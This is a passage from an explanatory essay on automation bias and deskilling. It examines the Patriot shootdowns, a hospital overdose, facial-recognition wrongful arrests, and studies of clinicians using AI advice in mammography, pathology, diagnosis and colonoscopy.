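### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003: an automated classification

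The US Army's Patriot system tracks objects in the air, classifies them and guides missiles to destroy them. According to MIT Technology Review, operators see its classifications as icons on a screen, and the system sends coded signals asking aircraft to identify themselves as friendly. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

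In its 2004 report on the loss of the Tornado, Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not answer the identification signal, and the crew fired in self-defence. They had little other information with which to check the system's classification of the aircraft.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found three main weaknesses in the Patriot air-defence system. The identification signals performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises. Patriot units received too little information from other air-defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was also largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, where people would be too slow to respond. But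 in Iraq there were only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

As with the sepsis alarm, the problem is that the system is looking for something rare. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low misclassification rate can lead to a friendly aircraft being shot down.

The operators' training may also have left them less able to recognise friendly aircraft. In a July 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". Although this is an official admission of deskilling, it is not a before-and-after measurement of the officers' skills.

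The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, along with better identification and safe return corridors for aircraft. The U.S. Army reported changes to hardware, software and tactics. More control would help only if operators also had independent information about the target and time to use it, because otherwise they would be approving the system's classification by hand.

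### An antibiotic overdose, 2013: dismissed alerts and a robot

A nurse at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient 38 and a half tablets of an antibiotic he took regularly, instead of the one tablet he needed. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the error in *The Digital Doctor* (2015), partly from interviews with the staff involved.

The tablet contained 160 milligrams of the ingredient used to set the dose. Because the patient weighed less than 40 kilograms, hospital policy required the doctor to order by weight. A pharmacist asked her to correct the order to match the tablet, and she typed "160" into a field set to milligrams per kilogram. The software multiplied 160 by the patient's weight of 38.6 kilograms, which gave a dose of 6,176 milligrams.

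The doctor dismissed an overdose alert, and the pharmacist dismissed another. The alerts were correct, so dismissing them was under-reliance. Alert fatigue is a plausible reason, since pharmacists at the hospital received alerts on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month. A dispensing robot then packaged the tablets as instructed. A technician counting out 38 and a half tablets by hand might have questioned the dose.

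The nurse thought the dose was strange, but she was reassured when a barcode scan confirmed that the tablets matched the order. The scan could only show that the robot had filled the order correctly, not whether the dose was right. The patient swallowed all the tablets, had a seizure and survived.

Staff under-relied on one tool and over-relied on another within the same few hours. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each had reason to expect the others to catch a mistake, so they were less independent as safeguards than they looked. Wachter reports that the hospital later began to cut back its alerts. He also visited Boeing, whose engineers reserve the most intrusive cockpit warnings for the few situations that need immediate action, and argued that hospitals should rank their alerts similarly.

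### Wrongful arrests: a candidate treated as an identification

Facial-recognition software, which now uses machine learning, searches a database of photographs for the faces most similar to a picture of an unknown person. As with a fingerprint search, the right person may not be among the candidates it returns.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A facial recognition search using a blurred still from the shop's security video had returned his old driving-licence photograph. A warning on the search report said the result was an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest. A detective then put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked Williams out. She had seen the theft only on the video. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

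The line-up was not independent of the software's result, although it seemed to confirm it. The software picks people out of a large database because they resemble the person in the picture. A witness who compares a suspect with the same picture is likely to notice the same resemblance, whether or not the suspect is guilty. An alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint would have been a better test, because none of them depends on what the suspect looks like.

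*Arrested by AI*, a January 2025 investigation by *The Washington Post*, counted at least eight people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after facial-recognition matches. Of 23 police departments with detailed records, 15 had arrested people after a match without other evidence linking them to the crime. The number of wrongful arrests has grown since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a match, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. These are minimum figures, because many departments do not disclose when they use the software, and defendants may never learn that a facial-recognition search led to their arrest.

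Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a facial-recognition result alone, or move from a result to a photo line-up without independent evidence. Unlike the earlier warning on the search report, these rules restrict what a detective can do next.

### Advising, controlling and learning from examples

Aviation authorities gave pilots less freedom to reject TCAS commands after Überlingen, whereas the Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more say after the Patriot shootdowns. These opposite lessons about human control can both be right. The BFU argued that pilots have no better basis for a decision than TCAS once it issues a command, and one crew's independent choice can undo the coordination between aircraft. A Patriot operator with a working link to other radars might have information that the classification left out.

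Some designers have gone further and automated the response to the advice. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly a TCAS manoeuvre or has the flight director guide the pilot through it. With the autopilot engaged, the manoeuvre no longer depends on a startled pilot carrying out the command correctly. But if the command is wrong, the pilot must notice and take over, as with any other autopilot.

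The Patriot missile system is only partly a case of decision support, because its operators supervised a largely automatic process. The UCSF overdose involved both an alert that advised staff and a robot that dispensed the drug. Counting the robot as decision support along with the alert would obscure the point at which a person could no longer easily stop the error.

The older tools were also easier to investigate. BFU could establish why TCAS never reversed its commands at Überlingen, because engineers had specified the conditions for a reversal and the aircraft had not met them. Anyone can repeat the multiplication that produced 6,176 milligrams. A face-matching network has no written rule to explain why it ranked one man's photograph above another's. Lessons from older cases about how users respond to wrong advice may still apply to machine learning, but lessons about when the advice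 will be wrong are less likely to.

### Hindsight bias and the missing denominator

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff gave participants descriptions of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Participants who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than those who were told no outcome. The effect persisted when he asked them to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

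Knowing the outcome also affects judgements of blame. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases that existed in two versions, with identical care but a temporary injury in one and a permanent injury in the other. The share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one.

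The Überlingen timeline shows that both aircraft were descending, but the Tupolev crew could not tell this at the time. The controller told them the other aircraft was ahead to their right when it was to their left, and their navigator thought it would pass beneath them. To judge their decision fairly, an investigator has to set aside what only the recorders later revealed. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU's Überlingen Accident Report*, rebuilt the events from the viewpoints of both crews and the controller. This helps show what each of them could have known, but it can't remove hindsight bias, because the analyst still knows about the collision and chooses which details to include.

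A single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that trained professionals never dismiss a correct alert, but it can't show how often they do. Investigators start from disasters, so they rarely hear about the nurse who questioned an absurd dose or the detective who checked an alibi and ruled out a suspect the tool had suggested.

An accident rate can look very different depending on its denominator. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the Patriot's friendly-fire rate at 18% of engagements, which corresponds to two aircraft among 11 targets. Across the 41,000 coalition flights, the same two shootdowns come to about one in 20,000. The first figure is a rough guide to how far an operator should have trusted a decision to fire, while the second is closer to a pilot's risk on a single flight. Neither measures how many people the nine missile interceptions saved.

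Radar records provide some of the information about TCAS that accident reports leave out. Michalski and Drozdowski found 1,256 initial commands in about nine million flight hours, or one in roughly 7,200 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every nine years, so pilots get almost no practice in responding during routine flying. Aircraft passed at a greater vertical distance when pilots followed the commands correctly than when they did not. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* also cites safety studies that confirmed a significant benefit from TCAS and found that poor responses would seriously reduce it. These findings support following TCAS, but they do not show how many collisions it prevented, because most of the aircraft that received commands would probably have missed each other anyway.

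## Experiments with correct and incorrect advice

Unlike accident reports, experiments can show how often professionals follow wrong advice. In the most informative design, professionals judge the same cases with no advice, with correct advice, and with wrong advice that the researchers have planted.

Suppose doctors read a set of X-rays correctly 70% of the time alone, 85% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Correct advice raises their accuracy by 15 percentage points, and wrong advice lowers it by 30. If researchers didn't also test doctors without advice, they would see only the 45-point gap between 85% and 40%, and couldn't tell how much of it was harm from wrong advice. Even doctors who ignored all wrong advice would show a 15-point gap, because they would still score 70% on those cases. Several of the best-known experiments don't include a no-advice condition.

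Planting errors also lets researchers separate the effect of the advice from the difficulty of the case, since real tools tend to fail on hard cases. They can hold difficulty constant by showing the same X-ray to three groups, one with correct advice, one with wrong advice and one with none. But a planted error may not resemble a real one. Software might understandably overlook a hairline crack, whereas a researcher might mark a plainly healthy bone as broken.

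### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Some of the earliest experiments on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simplified flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Some also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The gauges were always right, while the aid was very reliable but sometimes failed. When it failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events. Both groups had the same gauges, so the aid must have caused most of these omission errors.

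The students also made commission errors, following the aid about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted its recommendation. Skitka and colleagues have argued that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information" (quoted in *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine). The missed gauges fit this attention account of automation bias well.

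Unlike students, professional pilots habitually cross-check instruments. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already tested 25 of them in *Automation Bias* (1998). In simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by not loading a new altitude correctly, and the pilots missed about 55% of these failures. A message also falsely reported an engine fire while the other engine instruments looked normal. Nearly all the pilots who saw it shut down the engine, although they said afterwards that such a message would not be enough by itself to diagnose a fire. Some remembered other signs of fire that the simulator had never shown.

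Those false memories matter when researchers study automation bias by interviewing users, because a pilot who sincerely recalls checking the instruments may not have done so.

No pilots flew the same flights without the automation, so the 55% figure doesn't show how many failures pilots would have missed anyway. The false fire message is easier to interpret, because without it the pilots would have had no reason to shut down a healthy engine.

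The researchers also told some of the pilots that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case a hospital or airline couldn't reproduce the effect by telling its staff they are accountable.

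### Mammograms with simulated AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and deliberately gave them some wrong advice. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category in BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each time, a simulated system that the researchers presented as AI suggested a category. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

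The group sizes in the table come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The last two columns apply the formula for assisted accuracy to these results, first with the experiment's error rate of 30% and then with a rate of 2%.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion | Overall, 30% of suggestions wrong | Overall, 2% of suggestions wrong |
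|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 79% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 80% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 82% |

Experience gave some protection. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. They were also less influenced by suggested categories that were too high, scoring 1.2 on the researchers' measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 4.0 for the inexperienced. This seems to conflict with the view of Janhonen and colleagues that experts are no safer than amateurs, though they were writing about complacency, which builds up over a longer time. The very experienced group also had only five radiologists, so one or two unusual ones could have changed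 its average noticeably.

Dratsch and colleagues compared readings made with correct and incorrect suggestions, but did not compare either with unassisted readings. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists is therefore larger than the harm from incorrect suggestions, unless correct ones gave them no help. The comparison is also fair only if the mammograms with incorrect suggestions were no harder to classify than the others.

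Even when the system suggested the right category, the radiologists gave the wrong one for about one mammogram in five. This is under-reliance, and it was common in an experiment that researchers often cite as proof of over-reliance.

A good tool would be wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. If the radiologists responded the same way to a tool that was wrong 2% of the time, its errors would lower their overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, though some patients would still get a wrong reading because of the tool. Sánchez treats findings from simulated reading experiments as signals that need to be confirmed in practice.

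According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested that users who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. The results with pilots suggest that it is hard to make people feel accountable.

### Missed cancers and where radiologists look

The system in Dratsch's experiment always offered a category, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when software flags nothing. A later study in *Radiology*, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, looked at cancers that the AI had failed to flag. Readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave these false-negative results.

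The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. Readers fixed their gaze on the images less often and for less time when the AI had missed the cancer. This supports the attention account more directly than a count of errors does. But the cancers the AI missed may also have been fainter, which would make them less likely to draw a reader's gaze even without the AI. A convincing test would therefore need to use the same images with and without the AI's result.

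More marks had a cost too. Readers took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none.

A commercial tool influenced trainee radiologists in Romania much less. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten trainees each classify 223 breasts, then reassess them four weeks later with the tool's output. The trainees changed the category in 9.7% of 2,230 readings, raising it 125 times and lowering it 91 times. Measured against two experts' agreed opinion, their sensitivity to suspicious findings rose from 72.0% to 82.3%.

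These trainees were less experienced than most of Dratsch's radiologists, so if inexperience simply led to deference, the tool should have influenced them more. But they had already committed to an answer, which the researchers showed them again at the second reading, and the tool's errors were real rather than planted. Either difference could explain the smaller influence. No one reread the images without the tool, so some of the 216 changes may have been second thoughts that the tool did not cause.

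### Flawed advice from a language model

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis with a fluent argument for it. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured how far such advice misleads physicians. They gave six invented cases to each of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. The physicians could choose whether to consult advice from GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received advice without errors. The other half received advice in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six cases.

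About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician. The group with flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports average scores of 73% with flawed advice and 85% with error-free advice. If the three altered cases account for the whole 12-point difference, scores on those cases were about 24 points lower with flawed advice.

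Random assignment makes it unlikely that weaker physicians in one group explain the result. The result also shows that a 20-hour course did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, though it may have helped. Testing whether it helped would have required a group of physicians without the training.

Like Dratsch's experiment, the trial had no comparison group working without AI, so the 12-point difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of good advice. If GPT-4o's correct suggestions raised scores a lot, physicians with the flawed version might have done no worse than physicians working alone. This seems a real possibility, because physicians who take advice on difficult cases presumably expect it to help.

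### A real model's mistakes in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real model's errors and also measured how experts performed without assistance. They first asked 28 pathology experts to estimate, unaided, the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells may miss a mutation. Pathologists usually estimate it by eye, and they often disagree. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with the model's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

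The model was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some of those came from collections unlike its training data. Its advice still reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The result is different when the outcome is a decision. One method of DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert switched sides to agree with the model. Of these switches, 29 were from wrong to right and 38 were from right to wrong, so by this measure the experts would have done slightly better to keep their first answers in those cases.

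Both results can be true. Suppose a sample contains 24% tumour cells. An expert first estimates 10%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 26%. The error shrinks from 14 points to 2, but the sample now appears to have enough tumour cells for a test when it doesn't. A hospital that looked only at the average error would count this as an improvement.

The researchers report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful changes divided by all 560 assisted estimates. The 560 include the estimates for which the model was right, so the rate isn't comparable with the error rates in Dratsch's experiment, which cover only wrong suggestions. Some of the experts might also have made harmful changes on a second reading without the model, because these estimates vary so much. A group that estimated twice without the model would have shown how many.

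Numerical estimates allow a finer measure than right or wrong. If *I* is a person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight of advice is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*).

An expert who starts at 20%, sees advice of 40% and ends at 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means ignoring the advice, and a weight of one means adopting it completely.

Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the estimates and found a weight of 0.44 for the AI and 0.55 for the expert's own earlier figure. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown. There were 19 harmful changes across the 25% line in each condition, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, that difference is suggestive at best.

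The researchers describe a weight of 0.44 as moderate anchoring. It is higher than the 0.3 or so that people typically give to advice, but moving about halfway towards a good adviser's estimate can be sensible, as in the blood clot example. It matters more whether people give less weight to poor advice. The experts did, but they still gave it some. The experiment does not establish anchoring in the strict sense, which is an effect of the order in which people see information, because every expert made an estimate alone first.

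Experts gave the AI less weight if they were more experienced or had felt more confident without it, and more weight if they felt more confident while using it. Confidence during assisted work is therefore a poor sign that someone has checked the advice. Similarly, clinicians in the eye-care experiment felt more confident even after switching to a wrong answer.

### The order of a fingerprint list

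The order of a tool's results can mislead people even when the tool gives no false information. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues tested this with 23 fingerprint examiners in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012). They added 3,680 lists from a fingerprint database to the examiners' normal casework, 160 for each examiner, with 15 candidate prints on each list. The researchers knew which print was the true match and moved it up or down the list.

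The position of the match in the list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were also more likely to match the crime-scene print to the wrong person's print when that print was near the top of the list, sometimes even when the right one was further down.

Examiners have good reason to expect the match near the top of the list. But a wrong print near the top is a close lookalike, as Robert Williams's photograph was in the Detroit case, so it is especially easy to mistake for the true match.

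The examiners made these comparisons as part of their ordinary work, a condition the mammography and language-model experiments could not reproduce. The result is therefore less open to the objection that people take more risks when nothing depends on the answer. The effect may differ in size, though, for analysts who search for faces or suspicious payments.

### Correct advice that professionals reject

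Under-reliance has received less attention, but it can waste most of a good tool's value. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read chest X-rays with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but on average its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses, whereas the clinical history did.

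To find out why, the researchers compared the radiologists' stated probabilities with those an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image. A rib shadow that resembles a tumour, for example, may lead both the radiologist and the AI to the same error, so their agreement is only weak evidence of a tumour.

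These two mistakes explain how the same person can both over-rely and under-rely on AI. A radiologist may dismiss the AI when it disagrees and become too sure when it repeats their own error. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would generally be better to give each case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and seldom to a radiologist with AI help. This calculation from experimental data leaves out who would be legally responsible for the cases the AI read alone.

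Emergency physicians made fuller use of correct advice in a simulation by Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*. The researchers showed 231 physicians in Turkey 20 chest X-rays, half from patients with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). The physicians saw each image first without a commercial tool's output and then with it. The researchers had included only images for which the tool's output was correct.

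On the harder images, physicians at first answered 339 times that there was no collapse. After they saw the tool's mark, they said they would order a CT scan in 211 of those cases (62%) but not in the other 128. Those 128 cases probably overstate under-reliance, because a physician who accepted the mark might have thought a scan unnecessary. The survey also produced contradictory answers in 30% of all responses. The tool never made a mistake, and tests with only correct advice can measure under-reliance but can't detect over-reliance, because a physician who agrees with everything looks like an ideal user.

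In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both errors together. Three physicians reviewed language models' answers to 315 cases with images, mostly drawn from medical exams and textbooks. One model, OpenAI's o3, was agentic, which means it could search the literature or use a clinical calculator while it worked, and it displayed these steps. The other answers came from o3 with its tools switched off and from an older model, GPT-4o. The physicians ranked the three answers to each case by how willing they would be to act on them. The researchers counted first place as trust and anything lower as distrust.

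| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that physicians ranked first (over-reliance) | 23.9% | 27.4% |
| Right answers that physicians ranked second or third (under-reliance) | 4.6% | 52.9% |

The ranking method may explain much of why under-reliance almost disappears in the table when tool use is visible. Physicians could put only one answer first, so if both versions of o3 were right, at least one had to rank lower, and the researchers counted that as distrust of a right answer. The 52.9% amounts to 37 cases, and in any of them where the version with tools was also right, a physician who ranked that version first made no mistake. If all three answers were wrong, one still ranked first and counted as over-reliance.

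In the same experiment, the physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 of the 315 cases, but it answered only about 110 of the 315 correctly. At least about 155 of the preferred chains of reasoning must therefore have ended in a wrong answer. The physicians may not have believed the reasoning they preferred, and they never had to commit to a diagnosis. Still, citations and visible steps made the reasoning more attractive without guaranteeing that it was sound. In 45% of the 265 cases, the physicians preferred it mainly because of its searches for literature and guidelines.

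### Whether people and AI do better together

Over-reliance and under-reliance both reduce what a professional and a tool achieve together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments to measure the overall loss. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people alone or AI alone scored higher in each experiment. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians regard as small.

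When people outperformed the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when advice about it is bad, while weaker performers overrule good advice and accept bad advice. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a user and a tool together did better than either alone only over a narrow range of tool accuracy.

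Combinations showed losses in performance on tasks that involved choosing between options, such as classifying an image, and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Most of the professional decisions discussed so far involve choosing between options.

Many of the 106 experiments used members of the public, so the average is weak evidence about radiologists or pilots. A hospital may also care more about whether the tool improves a doctor's performance than about whether the doctor and the tool together beat the better of the two alone. If the law requires a doctor to read each image, the hospital can't use the AI alone, and a combination that improves on the doctor is worthwhile even when it performs worse than the AI.

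The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, before most of the research on physicians and language models. A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fits the pattern. It randomly assigned physicians to diagnose written cases with conventional resources alone or with GPT-4 as well. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be due to chance.

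Physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed far better than they did. Some may have read its answer and preferred their own, as Agarwal's radiologists did. Others may have asked the model narrow questions, and so never seen an answer as good as the one that scored 92% when the researchers gave it the whole case. The first group would need better judgement about when to defer, and the second would need a better way to use the model. Experimenters cannot distinguish the two groups by scoring only the physicians' final answers, so they have to record what each physician asked and what the model replied.

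### Stakes, error rates and adaptation

Misclassifying a mammogram in an experiment harms nobody, so participants may make less effort than they would at work. They may instead make more because they know that researchers are watching, and it's hard to predict which effect will be stronger. Experiments also simplify the work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised research on language models in diagnosis has used fixed written cases, whereas a doctor in a consultation is still asking questions when the advice arrives. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure in a pathology laboratory comes from a long queue of samples, which a ten-second countdown may not imitate well.

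Researchers use unrealistically high error rates to keep their experiments small. Each radiologist in Dratsch's experiment saw 12 wrong suggestions among 40. If the tool had been wrong 2% of the time, each would have had to read 600 mammograms to see as many. An experiment of that size would be expensive, and few specialists would volunteer for it.

Frequent errors in the advice increase the total damage, but they may also make people suspicious. People may then catch a larger share of the errors than they would if errors were rare.

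Disease is also far more common in most experiments than in practice. Half of the X-rays in the Turkish simulation showed a collapsed lung, so the physicians had good reason to take every mark seriously. They might have responded differently after a few hundred normal X-rays and a dozen false alarms.

Experiments that last an hour or a day can't show how people adapt over months. Users may learn which kinds of cases a tool gets wrong and reject its mistakes more often, or they may become complacent. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment read faster as they worked through the 50 mammograms, which might mean that they were getting used to the interface or that they were already checking less.

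## Studies of skill when the tool is taken away

Some researchers have followed professionals for months or years to see how well they still work without a tool.

Much of the medical evidence of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one. Higher detection rates reduce patients' risk of later bowel cancer, so hospitals use the rate to judge quality. Detection tools draw a box around suspected growths on the live video.

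### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares unassisted colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced a detection tool in late 2021. Once introduced, the tool was available on some days but not on others. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

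| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they had not expected the drop to be so large and consistent.

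The patients in the two periods differed, but the recorded differences do not explain the fall. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after. Adenomas are more common in men, so this change should have raised the detection rate slightly. In the raw figures, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% (odds ratio 0.73). After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the fall was 31% (odds ratio 0.69). Unrecorded differences could still have contributed to the fall. Zhou also notes that the paper does not make clear whether patients were randomly assigned to unassisted examinations after the tool arrived.

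The endoscopists also became much busier, as the centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors with a heavier schedule may have had less time or been more tired. If so, detection should have fallen on days with the tool as well. The detection rate with the tool on was 3.1 percentage points lower than before the tool arrived, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

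The study did not report withdrawal times, which would have helped to test this explanation. Withdrawal time is how long an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out. Shorter inspections after the tool arrived would point to haste or reduced effort. If endoscopists spent just as long but found fewer adenomas, they may have been paying less attention or recognising growths less well.

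The baseline covered only three months. If detection happened to be unusually high then, it would probably have fallen afterwards without any change in skill (regression to the mean). Data from several earlier three-month periods, or from similar endoscopists who never received the tool, would have helped rule this out.

The fall may have involved mostly low-risk growths. Advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The endoscopists found cancer in six patients before and eight after. But advanced adenomas are rare enough that the study could have missed a large change. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.03 per colonoscopy to a rise of about 0.03, and 0.03 is about half the original figure.

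Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called it hypothesis-generating. That is fair, because too much else changed when the tool arrived to attribute the whole subsequent fall in unassisted detection to the tool.

### Why the control arm matters

The Polish study also gives a reason to question the randomised trials that support detection tools. In these trials, the same endoscopists perform some colonoscopies with the tool and others without it, as a control. If using the tool makes them worse at unassisted work, the control results fall and the tool looks more effective than it is.

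The comparison can be broken into two parts:

assisted now − unassisted now = (assisted now − unassisted before) + (unassisted before − unassisted now).

With the Polish figures, this is 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0. A trial that compared only the colonoscopies performed after the tool arrived would show a gain of 2.9 points from using it. But detection with the tool was 3.1 points lower than in the endoscopists' own earlier work. Chance could explain either difference, but the example shows how the choice of baseline can turn a tool's apparent benefit into a loss.

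Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which the detection rate was 44.7% with a tool and 36.7% without one. If exposure to the tools had lowered the control rate by six points, as in Poland, only two points of the eight-point difference would be a real gain. This calculation is hypothetical, because many endoscopists in the control groups may have had little or no previous exposure. Zhou considers the hypothesis hard to support without checking each trial for previous exposure.

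Budzyń and his co-authors point out that many observational studies, unlike the trials, have found no benefit from the tools. This could be because using the tool lowered doctors' unassisted performance in the trials' control arms, but differences in the patients or in how carefully doctors used the tool could also explain it. A better test would compare endoscopists' control results with their own unassisted results from before the trial. If the first explanation is right, the control results should be lower, and the gap wider for doctors who have used the tool more.

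A trial could also understate the tool's benefit if endoscopists learn from the tool's boxes and then find more growths on days without it.

### Three years of detection at a Japanese hospital

A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed endoscopists at one centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre installed a detection tool in half of its endoscopy rooms and distributed patients equally between rooms with and without it. The study included 53 endoscopists, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), and excluded examinations by novices.

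The researchers did not randomise patients, so they matched people from the two kinds of room who had similar recorded characteristics. This left 4,712 patients, half of them examined with the tool. They then tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total of how far results are above or below a target. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 to the total and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in 25 of 100 patients ends where they started, while one who finds them in 30 ends five points higher. When the total is plotted over time, the line bends downwards if skill fades.

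Okumura and colleagues grouped the endoscopists by the detection rates they had before the tool arrived. Those who had started at 25% or above continued to improve in the rooms without the tool. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change there, although they did better with the tool.

The improvement among doctors with high initial detection rates is the stronger evidence against deskilling. Luck affects any detection rate, so some of these doctors should have scored lower later even if their skill stayed the same. For the same reason, doctors with low initial rates should have scored higher later, so their unchanged rates could hide a small loss of skill.

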